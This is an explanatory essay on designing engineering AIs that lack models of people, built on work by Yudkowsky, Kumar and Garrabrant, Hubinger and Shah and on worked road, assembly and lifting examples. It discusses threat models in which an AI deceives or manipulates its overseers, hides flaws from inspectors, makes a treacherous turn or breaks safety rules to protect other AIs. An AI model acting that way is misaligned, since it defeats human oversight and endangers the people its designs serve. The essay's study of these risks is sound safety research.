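# Engineering requirements and AI designers that are meant to know nothing about people

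## Why anyone would want an engineering AI that does not model people

A designing AI is an AI system that produces or searches for engineering designs, such as an alloy, a bridge, or a molecule that sticks to a virus. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, worry that a machine able to design what no human engineer could may also be able to deceive the people who supervise it. But deception requires knowledge of the person deceived. To hide a flaw from an inspector, for example, a system needs some idea of what the inspector will look at and believe.

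A few researchers have asked whether an AI could be excellent at working with materials, machines and molecules while knowing too little about people to deceive them. Such an AI would lack a human model, meaning any internal representation that predicts what people do, want, believe or approve of. It would still be well worth having, because how a protein folds and how strong a weld is do not depend on what people think.

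### Three statements of the hope

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the earliest of the three for Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety. He uses "genie", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to mean an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie* describes one whose builders whitelist certain crude models of people beforehand and prevent it from modelling minds in any more detail. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, and the article compares the AI to a behaviourist from the days when respectable scientists avoided talking about what goes on inside a human head.

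Yudkowsky hoped that this restriction, which he called "very severe", would ease several problems at once. The AI would be worse at deceiving and manipulating its programmers, and less likely to simulate people in such detail that the simulations could themselves suffer. It would have a harder time redesigning itself, since that also requires understanding minds, and it would not spend effort imagining distant hostile superintelligences and what they might want from it. An AI with an excellent grasp of material objects and technology could still change humanity's whole situation. He did not think the restriction would be enough, because most of the theory of how to build a safe genie would still be missing. That includes the theory of corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let its operators correct it or switch it off.

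Yudkowsky's two sketches of how to build such an AI show how severe the restriction is. In the first, the AI detects when a modelling problem is about to become a mind-modelling problem and diverts it to the approved class of models. That requires a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human, which for Yudkowsky included attempts to model something else that humans partly affect. This is awkward for engineering because humans partly affect almost everything an engineer calculates, such as the load on a bridge at rush hour or the wear on a machine tool. In the second, the AI runs on a fully understood algorithm, does not improve itself, and never acquires much ability to model people, and human monitors approve each new subject. Yudkowsky saw that this becomes a problem if the system tries to open a new human-modelling domain every second, because somebody has to check each one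 by hand.

Yudkowsky came back to the idea in fiction. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces a list of principles for building a limited AI in an emergency, which *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* traces to his story *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*. One principle forbids the AI to model other minds in accurate detail. Another is to keep domains of thought apart, so that the AI is not reasoning about its operators while it works out how to build a molecular manipulator-head. The AI in this example does have a model of its operators, but is kept safe by never consulting it during design work. This is a weaker requirement than knowing nothing about people, and perhaps an easier one to meet.

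In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at Google's DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, urged the AI safety field to be more cautious about building human models into AI systems. Much safety research at the time did this on purpose. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers proposed that an AI should learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant asked for practical work on systems that do without human models altogether, and their running example was the design of a mass transit system for a new city. They also thought that builders should model humans either very well or not at all, and so should choose near the start of a project.

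The name "STEM AI" comes from Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI at the time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes an approach in which developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They then use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what happens inside a neural network) to make sure the model is not reasoning about anything outside these problems.

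Hubinger put each of his eleven proposals through the same four tests, and STEM AI came out with a mixed record:

- Outer alignment is the question whether people would be happy with a model that really did pursue its training objective to the limit. Hubinger thought that STEM AI probably fails. The best possible problem-solver would tend to acquire instrumental goals that put it at odds with humans, even though nobody trained it on humans.
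- Inner alignment is the question whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective at all. Here the sandbox is not enough by itself, since a model that considers only what is in the sandbox could still create another model that considers what lies outside. Hubinger wanted a further safeguard. Developers could try to prevent any optimising process from arising inside the model, or they could make sure that any such process is "myopic", which means that it picks its outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their consequences. He expected the absence of human models to make either safeguard easier to enforce.
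- Training competitiveness asks whether a leading developer could afford to train this way without losing its lead. The answer depends on how hard machine learning finds scientific problems compared with, say, language.
- Performance competitiveness asks whether the finished system does the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Confinement to STEM could narrow its uses enormously. On the other hand, Hubinger thought that protein folding or nanotechnology might bring economic gains larger than those from any other kind of advanced AI.

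His most damaging remark is that STEM AI could not help make later AI systems safe, because aligning an AI with humans means thinking about humans. Many researchers hope to use the first powerful AI systems for this work, and STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that rules it out. The world could end up with new technology that makes powerful AI easier to build, but no better idea of how to control it.

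The word "abstract" is important in Hubinger's definition because most engineering problems, unlike abstract ones, do not come with a specification already written.

### What human models make worse

Kumar and Garrabrant gave four reasons for leaving human models out. The first is that passing a human audit is weaker evidence that a design is good if the system that produced it knows what looks good to people.

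The next reason concerns bugs. Researchers with a sound theory of safe AI could still make a mistake in the implementation, and the system's unintended behaviour would then draw on whatever it knows. The worst outcomes require knowledge of what people value and how they react, so they are more likely if the system has that knowledge than if it knows only about puzzles or crystals. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a sign error. Reversing the sign in an AI that maximises something abstract makes it minimise that thing, whereas reversing it in an AI that contains an accurate account of human preferences makes it work to bring about what people most want to avoid.

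A good psychological model could also make it easier for an AI to manipulate its supervisors, by helping it predict which mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook, and how they will respond to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that modelling humans is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small deviation from the intended design may turn an AI that models people into one that manipulates them. When security is poor, an AI that accurately represents what people care about, and tries to bring it about, also gives hostile outsiders something to threaten.

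An engineering AI that models only steel avoids the risk of what Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of beings that exist only inside a computation. A detailed enough model of a person may have whatever makes people's suffering matter, so a system that runs thousands of such models and deletes them might be doing something terrible without anyone noticing.

The last reason is the risk of unexpected agents. People have goals and choose means to reach them, so a system that predicts people well may come to contain parts that do the same. Such a part could work against the purpose of the whole system. Kumar and Garrabrant thought the added risk was small.

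These reasons are not equally strong. The arguments about mind crime and unexpected agents depend on the bold claim that predicting people tends to produce something person-like inside the machine. The arguments about audits and bugs depend only on the premise that a system can misuse what it knows, so they apply as much to a statistical table of human weaknesses as to a simulated mind.

By 2021 Garrabrant relied mainly on an argument about oversight that is missing from the 2019 list. People overseeing a powerful system try to tell from its internal workings whether it is doing what they intended, so they have to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable thinking. If the system's job is physics, they can forbid all thinking about people, which will look very different from thinking about physics. If the job involves modelling people, they have to distinguish modelling people in order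 to serve them from modelling people in order to manipulate them, and both use the same facts about the same people. Garrabrant was pessimistic about oversight in general. He guessed that twenty years of serious effort might enable researchers to tell superhuman thinking about physics from thinking about humans, but he saw no hope that they would learn to tell honest thinking about humans from manipulative thinking.

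The best argument seems to be that overseers can more easily check whether a system reasons about people at all than whether that reasoning is manipulative. The argument assumes only that nobody could see a system that models people drift into manipulating them, not that the drift will happen. It also implies that exceptions make oversight harder, because once a legitimate task requires the system to reason about people, overseers lose the easier check and have to rely on the harder one.

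Garrabrant acknowledged, against his own position, that a system that does not learn its way of reasoning from humans has to find one some other way, perhaps through a long search that resembles evolution, and that the result may be alien and hard to understand. He did not claim to know which risk is greater. He gave a moderate probability that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible probability that such systems could be enough to save the world.

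### Early objections

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raised the first difficulty, which is whether such an AI would be useful. Somebody has to turn a vague human wish into an exact task. If the AI isn't allowed to do this, then humans or another system that doesn't model humans must do it, and explicit specifications are known for leaving out things that people care about. The transit example is a problem here too, because a transit system is for passengers, and it is hard to see how anyone could specify one without including information about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it.

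Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later worked at DeepMind, made the same objection in terms of information. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and its users want very few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the range, so picking one behaviour out of a million takes about twenty bits. A useful AI has received many such bits and interpreted them correctly. But a system with many correct bits about what people want already understands people quite well, whether or not anyone calls the result a human model. On this account, the more useful an AI is, the less ignorant of people it can be. Shah concluded that the research would matter only in unusual futures where the most useful systems do not arrive first. That might happen if the world coordinated tightly, or if a single developer got far ahead of everyone else and then chose restraint.

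Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, left a sceptical comment under Arbital's entry. He would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He could hardly imagine researchers more or less solving the control of an AI and then getting into trouble because it started thinking about people. He thought that such an AI would have something deeply wrong with it, which would cause harm one way or another.

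Garrabrant's later argument partly addresses this. If the restriction is valuable because of what overseers can see, then a ban on thinking about people also works as an alarm, which is useful precisely when something is deeply wrong. But the argument doesn't address the complaint about effectiveness, and the alarm works only if transparency tools are good enough to detect when the AI is thinking about people.

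Shah mostly accepted that a STEM AI somewhat smarter than humans would be the safer option. It could not carry out what safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, because that takes a model of the people it turns against. But he was much more frightened of a STEM AI with capabilities far beyond the human level. If such a system has goals, it will probably seek resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including humans. It could learn about them very quickly, without ever having been taught to care what they want. Garrabrant did not dispute this, and said that he would not want to rely on such systems forever. The objection leaves the proposal standing as a temporary measure for machines within some limited range above human ability, though nobody has shown where that range ends.

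### The position in 2026

In 2019 and 2020, people could still imagine that the first very capable AI would be trained on puzzles and simulations. Kumar and Garrabrant remarked that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be far less likely to develop human models than one that learned from human text and video. But the leading general-purpose systems are now large language models, which first learn by predicting how pieces of human writing continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that language models learn to simulate many different characters during this stage, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. A shorter account of the same theory, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, notes that predicting text accurately involves, among other things, producing realistic conversations between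 people. The researchers are unsure how completely the theory explains the behaviour of AI assistants, but that uncertainty matters little here, because a system that can write a convincing quarrel between two colleagues has a human model by any reasonable definition.

Training on human-written text may also pass on human drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of these drives could explain some current misbehaviour, such as cases in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. It describes a remedy called "Scientist AI", which separates prediction from the pursuit of outcomes. Scientist AI still has to model people, because its predictor must evaluate their claims and goals without taking the claims as fact or adopting the goals. A related proposal in *AI and World Models* (2026), "Engineer AI", would produce only engineering devices and proofs of their safety that non-AI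 methods can check. It seems closely related to STEM AI, but it depends on a model of the world, as Scientist AI does, and the proposal assumes that Scientist AI's theories cover human social and mental life as well as nature. Both designs keep knowledge of people and try to make it harmless.

An AI without human models would now have to be deliberately built differently. At least one well-funded company, the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without human text, though for other reasons. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, its founder, a former DeepMind researcher, considers language models fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported a valuation of $5 billion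 in September. Shah had said in 2021 that he would probably bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without learning from humans, and Silver's investors are in effect betting that it can be done. Even their success would not produce a STEM AI, however, because a system that learns nothing from human data can still study people. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* quotes Silver's hope that a superintelligence will discover new forms of government and economics as well as of science and technology.

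Shah made the related point to Garrabrant that how much a system models people depends mainly on what its builders want it to do, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. Physics requires very little knowledge of people and marketing requires a great deal, but engineering is harder to place. A beam obeys the same equations whoever stands on it, but workers have to put it up, an authority has to approve it, and the people underneath will not always behave as the designer intended. If an AI has to understand all of these people to produce a good design, then the restriction is unworkable for engineering, regardless of any objections about cost or competition. Does good engineering design require that understanding?

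## What counts as a model of a human

Whether good design requires an understanding of people depends on how much knowledge counts as understanding. An engineer who writes "2.5 seconds" into a calculation may be using a fact about people, and so is an architect who imagines how a crowd will leave a burning theatre. An AI that can imagine the crowd might be able to use that ability to deceive people, which it could hardly do with the number alone.

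"Human model" can mean almost anything in this range. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use the term mainly for models that a system learns from expressions of human values, though they extend it to models of other aspects of human thinking and behaviour. Their example is a program that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They contrast this with what people want on reflection. A human model in their sense captures people's judgements, which can be wrong when people have little information or time.

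Few engineering calculations contain anything so elaborate, but a great many contain something about people.

### Four grades of human information

Sorting this information into four grades helps when comparing engineering requirements. The grades are new and meant only for that comparison, and they are not a standard in AI safety or engineering.

1. A fixed human quantity is a number about people that a calculation uses as a constant, such as a reaction time or the height of a driver's eyes above the road.
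2. Behavioural statistics record how often people do something under given conditions, such as how often tired operators misread a gauge.
3. A decision model represents people as agents who choose in the light of their goals and beliefs. It can answer questions about situations that nobody has observed, such as which route commuters will take once a new toll opens.
4. An overseer model represents the particular people who judge, approve or supervise the system's own output.

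A constant is the same in all circumstances. Statistics can vary across circumstances that somebody has measured, and a decision model extends to new ones. A model counts as an overseer model because of whom it describes, however crude it is. A table of the flaws that one inspector tends to miss would be an overseer model, and it would be enough to get a bad weld past her. A sophisticated model of commuters is less directly useful for fooling anyone in charge, although a system that understands how commuters choose can more easily learn to understand inspectors.

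In a 2021 debate with Garrabrant about human models, Shah proposed rating systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model humans, because he thought that treating this as a yes-or-no question leads people to say too many wrong things. He was right that the question has degrees, but a single scale measures only the amount of modelling. Knowing that a certain inspector never looks underneath the machine would help someone hide a crack there, while a census database would not, even though it contains far more information about people.

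The builders of a behaviorist genie need a yes-or-no test rather than a scale, because they must decide which models to whitelist. Arbital describes "an allowed class of human models" that is clearly safe because no model in it is sapient, meaning detailed enough to be a thinking being itself. Constants and tables pass this test easily, and so would any decision model engineers are likely to use. The test therefore addresses mind crime but does very little toward preventing manipulation, which Yudkowsky listed as a separate goal.

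He also considered an exception that would let the AI hold a more sophisticated model of some of the programmers' intentions, as long as the model was not good enough for the AI to manipulate them. This is awkward because the programmers are overseers, the people an AI designer should know least about. He probably considered the exception because an AI that takes instructions needs some idea of what its instructors mean. An AI given a complete specification would need the exception much less.

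### A worked example: stopping distance

A driver who comes over a hill and finds a stalled car ahead must be able to see it early enough to stop. Road designers calculate the necessary distance as

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed of the car, t is the time that passes before the driver brakes, and a is the rate at which the car then slows down. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking begins, and the other term is the distance it covers while braking.

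The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) publishes the guidance that American road designers use. FHWA's *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a chapter of a guide by the US Federal Highway Administration, gives AASHTO's assumptions as 2.5 seconds for t and 11.2 feet per second squared for a. FHWA's *Elements of Design* gives the deceleration in metric units as 3.4 m/s². At 100 km/h, or 27.78 m/s, the distance is

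d = 27.78 × 2.5 + 27.78²/(2 × 3.4) ≈ 69.4 + 113.5 ≈ 183 m.

The practical version of the formula, which Engineers Edge reproduces, has rounded coefficients and gives 184 m.

Suppose that only automated vehicles use the road and that they react in 0.5 seconds, an assumed figure. The first term falls to 13.9 m and the total to about 127 m, nearly a third less. The 2.5 seconds is a fact about drivers, since it changes when they are replaced. But the program that calculates the distance works the same way in both cases. It contains no representation of a driver, and it would treat t the same way whether it described a person, a computer or a valve.

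The reaction time used to calculate sight distance came from studies of drivers. The National Academies' *Key Components of Sight Distance* divides it into the time a driver needs to see the hazard, recognise it and decide what to do, and begin the manoeuvre. *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety* traces AASHTO's value of 2.5 seconds partly to an experiment in which Johansson and Rumar timed 321 drivers who expected to brake. They took 0.66 seconds on average, but about one in ten took 1.5 seconds or longer, and having to brake unexpectedly added roughly another second. AASHTO concluded from this and other research that 2.5 seconds is longer than 90% of drivers need. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Sight Distance* represents this whole mental process with a single number listed under the formula.

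Researchers can also correct the number without changing the program. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, reported on 3,921 crashes and near-crashes from a study that recorded ordinary people driving their cars. The mean reaction time was 1.3 seconds, and 90% of drivers reacted within 2.2 seconds. They recommended 2.2 seconds as the new constant and a slightly higher deceleration for fast roads, 11.8 feet per second squared. At 100 km/h, the two changes would shorten the stopping sight distance from 183 m to about 168 m. Savolainen, Gates and colleagues (2024), in *Acceleration, Deceleration, and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design of Highways*, proposed revisions of this kind that could make roads cheaper and quicker to build. Better knowledge of drivers can therefore save road builders money without adding any knowledge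 of people to their design software.

The driver is harder to remove from the formula than the automated example suggests, because the deceleration reflects how people brake as well as what cars can do. Designers once calculated braking distance from a friction factor, but AASHTO's deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared is only 0.35 g (g being the acceleration of gravity), whereas most vehicles can manage 0.4 g on a wet road even with bald tyres, according to FHWA. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019) labels this term "driver deceleration" in a closely related formula. The 127 m for automated vehicles therefore still allows for gentle human braking, and at 0.4 g it would be about 112 m.

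Even the design speed of a road is based on how people drive. The engineers who first proposed design speed, in 1936, defined it by the speed that the faster group of drivers would adopt, and an FHWA guide reports that drivers now routinely exceed it on bends. The guide also explains that limits on sideways force in bends go back to experiments in the 1940s on the comfort of blindfolded passengers. These limits reflect what people dislike, but a program can treat them as constants and keep to them without any notion of discomfort.

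A constant is not enough when people's behaviour varies with the situation. AASHTO considers the ordinary stopping distance sufficient for "reasonably competent and alert drivers" under ordinary circumstances, but recommends longer distances where drivers are likely to misread the scene or make a wrong decision. In those places it allows 3.0 seconds before braking on a rural road and 9.1 seconds on an urban one, which at 100 km/h requires 200 m and 370 m of visible road. If a driver on an urban road has to change speed, path or direction instead of stopping, it allows at least 14 seconds for the whole manoeuvre.

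A program can look up these behavioural statistics as easily as it can use a constant, but somebody has to identify the places that need them. AASHTO mentions toll plazas, unusual intersections, and areas where signs, traffic and advertisements compete for attention and create "visual noise". A designing AI that only lays a road along a given route can take this classification from a human engineer. But if it invents a new kind of junction, nobody has measured the conditions there. The AI then needs a decision model to predict what drivers will do, or a human has to predict it, or somebody has to build a trial junction and watch.

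### Task, knowledge and objective

People who argue about human models often confuse human information in the task with human information in what the system has learned or what it optimises. The road problem's task contains plenty of human information, including the reaction time, the eye height and the comfort limit. But the program that solves it may have learned nothing about people and may optimise only the amount of earth that builders have to move.

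A large language model working on a crystal structure knows a great deal about people, because people wrote the text it learned from, even though its task involves almost nothing about them. The task doesn't require this knowledge, but the system could still use it if it malfunctioned.

A system's objective can be about people even when its task and knowledge are not. Suppose developers train a system to design heat exchangers and reward it based on reviewers' ratings of the drawings. At the start, the system may not know that reviewers exist. But if the reviewers rate tidy drawings generously, producing them will raise the system's score, so training will push it towards a model of its overseers.

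Developers can remove information about people from the task by rewriting the specification, keep it out of the system's knowledge by training on other material, and remove it from the objective by replacing human reviewers with a physical test. Hubinger's STEM AI would have no such information in any of the three, which is why he needed abstract problems. Most of the reasons for wanting such a system concern its knowledge and its objective, so a few facts about people in the task would be tolerable if they did not reach the other two.

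*Thoughts on Human Models* describes a problem it calls "implicit human models", in which even a task that seems independent of people reveals a little information about the human motives behind it. Even puzzles do this, especially if their designers tuned them to stand in for problems that people care about. The road problem reveals more, because a clever enough system given only the constants could work out that the vehicles carry something that reacts slowly, looks out from about a metre above the road, and dislikes being pushed sideways.

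How much this matters depends on the amount and kind of information. If the designer could have chosen any reaction time from 0.1 to 10.0 seconds in steps of 0.1, there were 100 possibilities, so the choice of 2.5 conveys at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, which is far too little to reconstruct a driver's beliefs. A specification with many thousands of such numbers would reveal much more, and Shah's argument that a useful AI needs many correct bits of information about what its users want seems to apply.

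But Shah's argument doesn't distinguish between kinds of bits. Ten thousand exact dimensions for a turbine greatly narrow down the desired design but contain almost nothing about how the turbine's inspector thinks. A system can therefore have many bits about what people want from a turbine and very few about people themselves. The argument is much stronger for a hospital, where the specification would have to cover what nurses forget and what patients fear.

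### Mutual information as a test

If human information can leak into a system, overseers need a way to detect it. One candidate comes from information theory. The mutual information of two quantities X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose that drivers at a junction turn left half the time, so that there is one bit of uncertainty about each driver. If a system's guess is right nine times out of ten, whichever way the driver turns, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the guesses are no better than chance, it is zero.

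In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use mutual information to discuss audits and bugs. For audits, they consider the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement that checks those outputs, which they expect to be higher when the system models humans. For bugs, they want low mutual information between what the system knows and what humans prefer. In 2021 Garrabrant suggested that whether a system shares information with humans was roughly the most he expected transparency tools to be able to check.

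In the same discussion, Donald Hobson objected that mutual information is too broad a criterion, because almost any true knowledge has some bearing on people. Human bodies consist of ordinary chemicals and have bones that can hold them up in Earth's gravity, so a system that knows chemistry and the strength of gravity already has some information about them. If every system that knows physics fails the test, the test is useless for choosing among engineering AIs. Hobson thought a better measure would be closer to the mutual information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts about the universe. This is written I(K;H|B), where K is the system's knowledge, H is the facts about humans and B is the background.

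Garrabrant replied that he had meant mutual information only as something similar in spirit to what overseers might check, not as the actual measure. He speculated about "logical mutual information", a concept he thought nobody had yet invented.

Something like this does seem necessary, because the repaired test depends entirely on what goes into the background. If the background is only a physics textbook, a system that knows human anatomy fails the test, and so does one that knows human weaknesses. If the background is the complete physical state of the world, and people's behaviour follows from that state, then the system has no uncertainty about people left to reduce. Even a system with a perfect model of its inspector would score zero. Ordinary information theory doesn't account for the work of deriving one fact from another, which is most of the difference between knowing physics and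 knowing people. An adequate test would have to measure what a system has worked out about people, or could easily work out.

A test for a model of a human would have to distinguish facts by how they are used, because mutual information gives one bit about an inspector's habits the same weight as one bit about her shoe size. Engineers can list the facts about people in a simple road program by reading its inputs, but nobody yet has a comparable test for a large neural network.

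### The argument that engineering requires human models

Some conditions on a design are about the design alone, such as the load that a beam must carry. A human-facing requirement is one whose satisfaction depends on how people or institutions behave. The case for thinking that a designing AI cannot avoid human models runs as follows:

1. A useful design must meet human-facing requirements.
2. Whether it meets them depends on how people behave.
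3. Whoever ensures that the design meets them must predict that behaviour.
4. The designing AI must ensure that the design meets them.
5. Therefore the designing AI models people.

The opening premise is very plausible for a bridge or a hospital, but less so for an alloy or a catalyst, which people may encounter only as part of a larger product. Shah himself cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as evidence that AI can do some superhuman scientific work without humans. Each of the other premises leaves a way to avoid the conclusion.

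The first way to avoid modelling people is to remove them, so that nothing depends on their behaviour. A road for automated vehicles need not allow for drivers' reaction times, and a factory full of robots need not allow for assembly workers' mistakes. But this works only for people the system can do without. The automated vehicles still have passengers, who will find braking at the limit of the tyres uncomfortable, and somebody still has to mend the road surface when it breaks up.

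Engineers can also account for people without predicting their behavior, by designing for a constant or for the worst case. A road can be made safe for every driver who reacts within 2.5 seconds without anyone knowing how a particular driver will react. Building codes take the same approach. One limit is enough for stopping distance because slower drivers always need more road, so a distance that is safe for a 2.5-second reaction is also safe for a faster one. A medicine bottle needs two limits because it must be too hard for a small child to open but easy enough for an elderly patient, and there may be no design that meets both.

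Some drivers also take much longer than 2.5 seconds. Savolainen and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of 159 drivers facing unexpected hazards on real roads, in which one in twenty took 8.44 seconds or longer to react. Allowing for that delay at 100 km/h would take about 348 m of visible road, and no distance is enough for a driver who has fallen asleep. Deciding how slow a driver the road will allow for requires somebody to make a judgement about people and acceptable risk, even if the designing AI is given only the result. It is even harder to set a limit that covers an attacker, who looks for whatever the limit leaves out.

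The remaining option is to have someone else write the specification, and Kumar and Garrabrant's position depends on it. In *Thoughts on Human Models* they say that avoiding human models calls for a method by which "useful tasks are transformed into well-specified, human-independent tasks". They rule out help from any system that models humans, with good reason. If a second AI that understands people wrote the specification, it would bring back every danger the first AI was supposed to avoid, and it would also decide what the first AI builds. Road designers already meet the condition, since committees of people chose the 2.5 seconds. Those committees had decades, though, and cars changed slowly. An AI that designed a new kind of machine every week would raise questions about people faster than any committee could answer them.

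Even someone who rejects all of these ways out should be careful about the conclusion, because "predict" can mean very little. A road design program that allows 2.5 seconds for drivers to react relies on a prediction about them, and if that counts as modelling people, then modelling people can be harmless. The argument shows at most that the designing AI must hold the grade of information that the requirement demands. It threatens the whole idea only if common requirements demand decision models or overseer models, and the designing AI itself must hold them.

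A designing AI may also learn more than a requirement demands because the extra knowledge helps. Shah remarked that on a broad enough definition of "incentive" there will always be an incentive to model humans. The strength of that incentive depends largely on how the builders score the system. A road-designing AI gains nothing from knowing more about drivers if the builders score it on earthworks and hold the sight distance fixed. If they score it on the number of accidents, everything it can find out about drivers will help, including when they drink and what distracts them.

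## Designs that workers and suppliers can build

A design is manufacturable if a factory can make it repeatedly at an acceptable cost, using the machines, materials and workers it can get. Making it once is much easier. In *DFA*, Whitney (2004) quotes a saying to engineering students at MIT: "Just because you can make something doesn't mean you can manufacture it."

The stopping-distance formula represents a driver only by a reaction time, but assembly workers do more than react. They pick parts up, turn them the right way round, fit them, hold them in place and carry the heavy ones across the room, and a design can make each of these tasks easy or hard. If a designing AI has to understand workers to make their tasks easier, it will need a model of people for almost every product with more than one part.

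### Boothroyd and Dewhurst's method

Designers usually don't build the products they design, so engineers have developed methods, called design for manufacture and assembly, for finding production problems while a product is still a drawing. Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst developed the best-known method, and *Product design for manufacture and assembly* (Boothroyd, Dewhurst and Knight, 1994) gives the textbook account.

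The method begins by asking whether each part has to be separate from its neighbours. Whitney's version asks:

- Do the two parts move relative to each other after assembly?
- Do they have to be of different materials?
- Will anybody need to take them apart later, to use, repair, inspect or upgrade the product?

If the answer is no every time, the designer should consider merging the parts. Screws and other fasteners never count as necessary.

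The designer then estimates how long a person will take to assemble the product, using one table for picking up and turning a part and another for inserting it. *Reasoning* (Namouz, Summers and Mocko, 2012) reproduces some of the entries. A part longer than 15 mm and thicker than 2 mm takes 1.13 seconds to handle with one hand if it is easy to grasp, and 1.84 seconds if it is not. A tiny, thin, awkward part takes 2.98 seconds. Insertion takes 1.5 seconds when the part lines up easily, meets no resistance and stays where the worker puts it. It takes 7.5 seconds when the part is hard to align, resists, and must be held down during later steps.

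The two estimates combine into an index of assembly efficiency,

E = 3N/t

where N is the number of parts that have to be separate, t is the total estimated time in seconds, and 3 seconds is the time that a typical trouble-free part takes. The usual teaching example is a motor drive with 19 parts and an assembly time of 160 seconds. Only four of the parts have to be separate, so the index is 3 × 4/160 = 7.5%. A redesign with seven parts takes 46 seconds and scores 26%. Whitney gives 5% as typical of a kludge and 30% as typical of a good design.

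The index measures only ease of assembly. Whitney compares a heavy-duty staple gun, which scores 17% and could reach 25% with improvements, with a cheap one that scores 31%, and asks whether the cheap one is a better staple gun. He also quotes an engineer whose bosses banned screws. The team used snap fits instead, and the product fell apart when the bosses then demanded a drop test. An AI that optimised only the index would make the same sort of mistake, whether or not it knew about people.

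This calculation does contain information about people, since the times came from experiments in the 1970s with people working by hand, some of them graduate students, according to Whitney. But the information is limited to behavioural statistics, and it would be hard to work out from those how to get a bad part past an inspector.

One input to the method is whether a part is "easy to grasp and manipulate". A program can read size, thickness and symmetry from a computer model of the part, but ease of grasping is partly a matter of opinion. Namouz and colleagues trained 20 pairs of final-year engineering students in the method and asked them all to analyse the same clicker pen. They excluded the results of three pairs who had misread the tables, and the remaining time estimates ranged from 23.64 to 44.89 seconds, with a mean of 35.12.

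To automate the method, the researchers tried replacing the last subjective choice with the average of the two times it could lead to. This raised the mean estimate by about 15%, to 40.40 seconds, which is well within the variation of up to 50% that Boothroyd and Dewhurst expect. The result is less reassuring for individual designs, because some pairs' estimates rose by 3% and one rose by 50%. The averaged estimates were also slightly more scattered than the originals. Still, the researchers showed that a program can produce a usable rough figure without this human judgement.

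Even if a designing AI had to make the judgement itself, it would be learning about fingers, friction and tangled springs, which is a physical kind of knowledge about people. Whether somebody will want to open the product later is harder to judge, because it depends on how long owners keep things and whether they repair them. But a human engineer can settle this before the AI starts by marking the parts that must be removable.

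Much of the method's benefit doesn't depend on the worker. By Whitney's rough figures, parts make up 90% of the cost of a video recorder and labour only 5%. Boothroyd (1987), in *Design for assembly*, found that redesign can greatly reduce a product's cost even when assembly accounts for little of that cost. An AI designer that merged parts wherever it could would achieve much of this saving without knowing anything about human hands.

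### How much a worker can lift

Weight limits are another case in which a great deal of research on workers ends up as a short formula. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes an equation for the heaviest load that most workers can safely lift with two hands over a shift. In its metric form, which Medical Algorithms' *Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation* sets out, the recommended limit is

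RWL = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

The 23 kg is the limit under ideal conditions, and each multiplier reduces it for something that makes the lift harder:

- HM = 25/H, where H is the horizontal distance in centimetres from the ankles to the hands.
- VM = 1 − 0.003 × |V − 75|, where V is the height of the hands above the floor in centimetres.
- DM = 0.82 + 4.5/D, where D is the vertical distance the load travels in centimetres.
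- AM = 1 − 0.0032 × A, where A is the angle in degrees through which the worker twists.
- FM and CM allow for frequent lifting and a poor grip, and both equal 1 for an occasional lift with good handles.

Suppose that a worker lifts a 15 kg pump from a low shelf to a bench. The hands start 40 cm in front of the ankles and 30 cm above the floor, the pump rises 70 cm, and the worker twists by 30 degrees. The limit at the start of the lift is

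23 × 0.625 × 0.865 × 0.884 × 0.904 ≈ 9.9 kg

so the pump is about one and a half times too heavy. If the AI redesigns the pump so that the worker can hold it 25 cm from the ankles, HM becomes 1 and the limit rises to 15.9 kg. The design now passes, although the AI has only moved some handles and made a casting narrower.

These constants are based on a lot of knowledge about people. The expert committee that NIOSH convened in 1985 reviewed research on workers' physiology, forces in the body and injury rates, along with "psychophysical" studies, which ask people what load they find acceptable. The formula is therefore based partly on people's opinions, like the comfort limits for bends in a road. According to NIOSH (2021), later studies confirmed that the ratio of a load to its recommended limit is a useful measure of risk.

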